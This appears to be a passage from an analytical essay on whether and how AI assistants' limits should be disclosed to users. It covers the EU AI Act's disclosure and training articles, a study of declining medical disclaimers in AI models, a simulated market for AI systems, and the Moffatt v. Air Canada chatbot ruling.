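One reason to require disclosure of an assistant's limits is that it might prevent harm. The experiments with warnings and training are evidence for or against this. If people accept as many wrong answers after a warning as before, this reason fails.

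People may also have a right to know how reliable a system is before they use it. A surgeon should tell a patient that an operation fails one time in twenty, even though knowing this won't make it more likely to succeed, because the patient has to decide whether to take the risk. If a maker knows that its assistant often gets drug interactions wrong, someone who takes a blood thinner could fairly complain that nobody told her, even if she could never have spotted the mistake. This reason for telling users doesn't depend on how many errors they catch, so experiments in which warned users still miss errors don't refute it.

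It does require the message to arrive before the decision and to be specific enough to affect it. A line of small print saying that AI can make mistakes barely meets that standard, because it doesn't help anyone decide whether to ask about a blood thinner.

One objection to relying on disclosure is that it shifts responsibility to users who cannot bear it. The maker can measure the assistant's error rate, change the assistant, and spread the cost of its mistakes over millions of customers. A user sees one answer at a time and often lacks the time or knowledge to check it. Yet once the maker has warned users, it can blame them for accepting a wrong answer.

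One argument against holding makers responsible for every error is that users know their own stakes. A question about the highest safe dose of a painkiller might come from a novelist or from the parent of a sick child, and only the person asking knows how much harm a mistake would do. A maker with that responsibility would probably refuse such questions from everyone. That would protect the parent from a wrong answer, but it would also deny both of them the correct answers, which matter most to people who cannot easily see a doctor.

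A maker can owe users information and still be responsible for errors, so the objection and the reply are compatible. A car's manual lists the limits of its cruise control, but the manufacturer is still responsible for faulty brakes. It is harder to decide which errors a user who has received the information should be expected to catch.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from *deployers*, who use them professionally. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a law firm that uses ChatGPT is a deployer. Someone who asks ChatGPT about her own headache is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal use.

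The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text and marks the changes. Four articles require some form of disclosure or training.

| Article | Requirement | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers support the AI literacy of their staff | All AI systems | 2 February 2025; current wording since 27 July 2026 |
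| 13 | Instructions tell deployers what the system can and cannot do | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Human overseers can understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 50 | People learn that they are dealing with an AI | Systems that interact with people, whether or not they are high-risk | 2 August 2026 |

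The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the starting date for Article 4, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria* gives the one for chatbots under Article 50. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the earlier of the two dates applies to sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including some kinds of biometric identification. The later date applies to systems covered by Annex I, such as AI safety components in certain regulated products.

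Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden on smaller ones.

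A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new duty as an "obligation of means", so organisations must make an effort but don't have to achieve a set result. The old wording also required only best efforts, so the change is smaller than the preamble suggests. But the amendment removed the words "sufficient level", the only standard by which a regulator could have judged what the training achieved. Removing it is partly defensible, because nobody has established what level is sufficient. Even physicians with 20 hours of training did worse when some of an AI's advice was wrong. Without that standard, though, an employer could probably comply with a short video that its staff soon forget.

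The Act's definition of AI literacy covers the skills and knowledge needed to make informed use of AI, and awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harm, but it doesn't mention checking an AI's output. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and these could encourage employers to let staff practise catching errors. Article 4 does not cover customers or members of the public.

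Article 13 comes closest to requiring a statement of limits. A high-risk system's instructions must give its tested level of accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups of people. A provider that knew of a failure pattern would therefore have to disclose it.

The instructions must be both "concise" and "complete", which may be hard to reconcile. A list of 41 limits helped drivers no more than two examples did. The instructions also go to the deployer, such as a hospital, and not necessarily to the physician who reads the recommendation, so someone at the hospital may have to pass the information on.

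Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this psychological tendency in a statute. The provider must make awareness of the bias possible but does not have to ensure that overseers resist it, and Skitka's student participants still made many errors after learning about it.

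For certain biometric identification systems, Article 14 requires more than awareness. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although the law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The checks are required even when nobody doubts the identification. Skitka found no benefit from having people work in pairs, but two independent checks could work better if both people have the time and evidence to make them.

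Article 50 applies to ordinary assistants. As Blanchard and colleagues summarise it, users must be informed and AI-generated content must be identifiable. The Commission has issued draft guidelines on these duties, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Users who know that a chatbot is an AI still don't know where it makes mistakes, and a banner saying only that it was an AI had no detectable effect in the experiment on sycophancy. The information may matter more in a customer service chat, where people could think they are writing to an employee. The right to know justifies Article 50 better than error prevention does, because people can reasonably want to know whether they are talking to a person, whatever they do with the answer.

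Articles 13 and 14 will probably not apply to most everyday uses of a general assistant. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's statements in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. An assistant that its provider offers for general use would usually fall outside the high-risk categories, even if a user asks it about chest pain. The most detailed disclosure duties therefore leave out many of the people least able to check an answer.

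None of the four articles shows that an informed person will catch an error. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems, but it describes tests of whether the system performs consistently, not of how people perform when they use it. The British trial of medical assistants showed that the two can differ greatly. Article 14 does require that people can oversee a system "effectively", so a regulator could ask for evidence from tests with users, but the article doesn't specify what that evidence should be.

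### Why warnings come last in product safety

To make a product safe, engineers first try to remove the hazard. If they can't, they guard against it, and they rely on warnings only for the danger that remains. The maker of a kitchen slicer might redesign it so that fingers cannot reach the blade. Failing that, it could add a guard that stops the motor when opened. A "sharp blade" label protects people least, because it works only if every user reads it and remembers it every time.

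Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must then control the risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give deployers the information required by Article 13 and, where appropriate, train them. Providing this information does not excuse a provider from making feasible improvements to the design.

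The same order would suit invented legal citations. A maker could have its assistant retrieve rulings from a database to give it real cases to cite. The maker could also have software look up every citation and block any to a case that does not exist. Lawyers would still need a warning that a real case may not support the argument, but they would no longer have to remember to check that each case exists. Blanchard and colleagues make a related distinction between measures that improve an assistant's answers and those that change how users respond to them.

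Applying this order to a general assistant is harder, because the hazard and the benefit often come from the same ability. A guard doesn't stop a slicer from slicing, but an assistant that refuses every question about medicines can't help someone who needs a correct answer about one. A narrower safeguard, such as requiring the assistant to ask whether a headache came on suddenly before reassuring the user, would preserve more of the benefit.

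Safeguards are easiest to build where software can check the answer. A warning may be the only protection when an assistant gives an opinion on a quarrel between friends, but users cannot easily check that opinion either.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Some companies' AI models have stopped warning users that they are not qualified to give medical advice, a warning that was once fairly common. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek on 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online. They also showed models from the first four companies 1,500 medical images, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They submitted each question and image three times to each model and counted how often the response said that the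 model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. According to EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*, MIT Technology Review covered the study, which had not yet passed peer review.

| Year of the models | Answers to medical questions with a disclaimer | Responses to medical images with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | No models tested |
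| 2023 | 12.4% | 19.6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | No overall figure given |
| 2025 | 0.97% | 1.05% |

The decline in disclaimers in answers to questions is large, but a few models strongly influence the yearly figures. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. Among the nine models for 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and seems to account for most of the average. The researchers ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the years refer to the models and not to what users saw at the time.

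The paper's 2025 figure for images, 1.05%, does not fit its other results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, while the other three models from that year included almost none. A simple average of the four models is about 10%. Disclaimers still became less common, but by much less than the published figure suggests.

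The definition was also narrow. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor, because it does not state a limit of the model. That advice could be more useful to a patient than a statement that an AI is not a doctor. The researchers also accessed the models through programming interfaces, so their figures do not cover the standing notice that users see below a chat box.

Disclaimers were also rare where patients most needed them. Across all years, they accompanied 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment and 12.6% of those about mental health, but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about the safety of medicines, such as whether ginseng is safe to take with a blood thinner.

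Models that diagnosed more accurately from images tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). Makers may have decided that better models needed fewer warnings. Sharma and colleagues see a danger in reducing warnings this way, because even a very accurate model cannot replace a doctor. They recommend compulsory disclaimers that adapt to how serious the case is. They couldn't determine why disclaimers declined, because makers do not publish how their models' safety features work.

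How much patients lost without disclaimers depends on the reason for informing them. If the aim is to prevent harm, disclaimers may have helped somewhat, but experiments on them have given mixed results. If patients have a right to information, they clearly lost something, but not very much, because the disclaimers stated only that an AI was not a doctor and did not include how often the model misread mammograms. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so these rates may not describe current assistants.

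### Choosing between systems

Disclosure could prevent harm even if no reader catches an error, because it could lead people to choose better systems. Makers of unreliable systems would then lose customers and have a reason to improve their products. Erlei and his co-authors cite research finding that prominent hygiene grades improved practices and drew customers to better-rated restaurants. But public ratings of healthcare providers also led some of them to select their patients to improve their own results.

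Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, simulated a market for AI systems. Over ten rounds, participants worked on three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews. They could make a decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them low-quality. Economists call such products *lemons*, after the bad used cars that buyers can't tell from good ones.

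Each system had an accuracy score and a data quality score, which represented how well it would handle new cases. The researchers varied the share of lemons and which scores participants could see. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only accuracy, and one group, in the market with the most lemons, saw both.

People who saw neither score delegated too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. Seeing the accuracy score did not change how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. This improvement was enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, although it shrank when lemons dominated the market.

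Participants who saw both scores, and so had full information, avoided the lemons. But they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems they could see were right 90% of the time, and did around 20% worse than if they had delegated everything.

Erlei and colleagues favour simple, enforceable disclosure rules over detailed reports. They note that people who saw only the accuracy score in the market with the fewest lemons did as well as people who saw both scores in the market with the most. This is weak support for simple disclosure, because the second group faced a much harder choice and the extra score may have made up for the additional lemons. It would be fairer to compare people who saw one score with people who saw both in the same market.

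The experiment suggests that disclosing a system's quality helps users choose a system more than it helps them know when to doubt it. But choosing was easier in the experiment than in real life, because the scores were true and every system reported them in the same way. Erlei and colleagues note that real suppliers have reasons to publicise favourable results and hide unfavourable ones. For general assistants, comparable scores would also have to cover specific tasks, and someone other than the maker would have to check them.

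### Who pays for a chatbot's mistake

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal had to decide whether Air Canada was responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that people who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued.

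The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the airline's website. According to that page, customers could not request the reduction after completing their travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and later one back, and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused. A representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

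The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The airline made three arguments:

- *It was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.* The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything there.
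- *The correct information was available on another page.* The airline did not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another.
- *Its contract terms protected it.* The airline had not supplied the relevant terms, so it could not prove this defence.

Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $1,640.36, but the calculation uses $1,630.36, so the damages appear to be $10 too low.)

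Moffatt could have discovered the error with one click. The tribunal still found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the information, because a customer could not fairly be expected to check it.

Blanchard and colleagues cite the case as evidence that disclosure gives an organisation only limited protection from liability. The evidence is weak because the decision mentions no warning that the chatbot could be wrong. The airline pointed to the correct policy on another page, but that is different from telling customers that its chatbot is unreliable. If the chatbot had prominently told customers to confirm fares on the policy page, the airline could have argued that relying on the chatbot alone was unreasonable. The tribunal's view that customers need not double-check an airline's website would count against that argument, but the tribunal did not have to decide the point. A defence based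 on contract terms also remains possible.

The ruling has limited authority because it comes from a small claims tribunal. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision, but the publication still advises companies to warn consumers of a system's limits. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that follow a program written in advance.

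The Moffatt decision also doesn't settle who is responsible when a person consults a general assistant directly. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling Moffatt a service, and it could easily have checked the information it gave about its own fares. The maker of a general assistant cannot check every answer against a policy it wrote.

Like Moffatt, the lawyers who filed invented citations had relied on a chatbot's answer without checking it, but courts have treated such filings as failures of professional verification. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that responsibility seems to depend on how organisations and professionals verify an AI's output, and not only on whether anyone disclosed that it could be wrong. A lawyer must check a citation whether or not the assistant carries a warning, whereas an airline's customer can expect the airline to have checked its own website.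 Patients who ask a general assistant about their medicines have no professional duty to check the answer, and no company has checked it for them.
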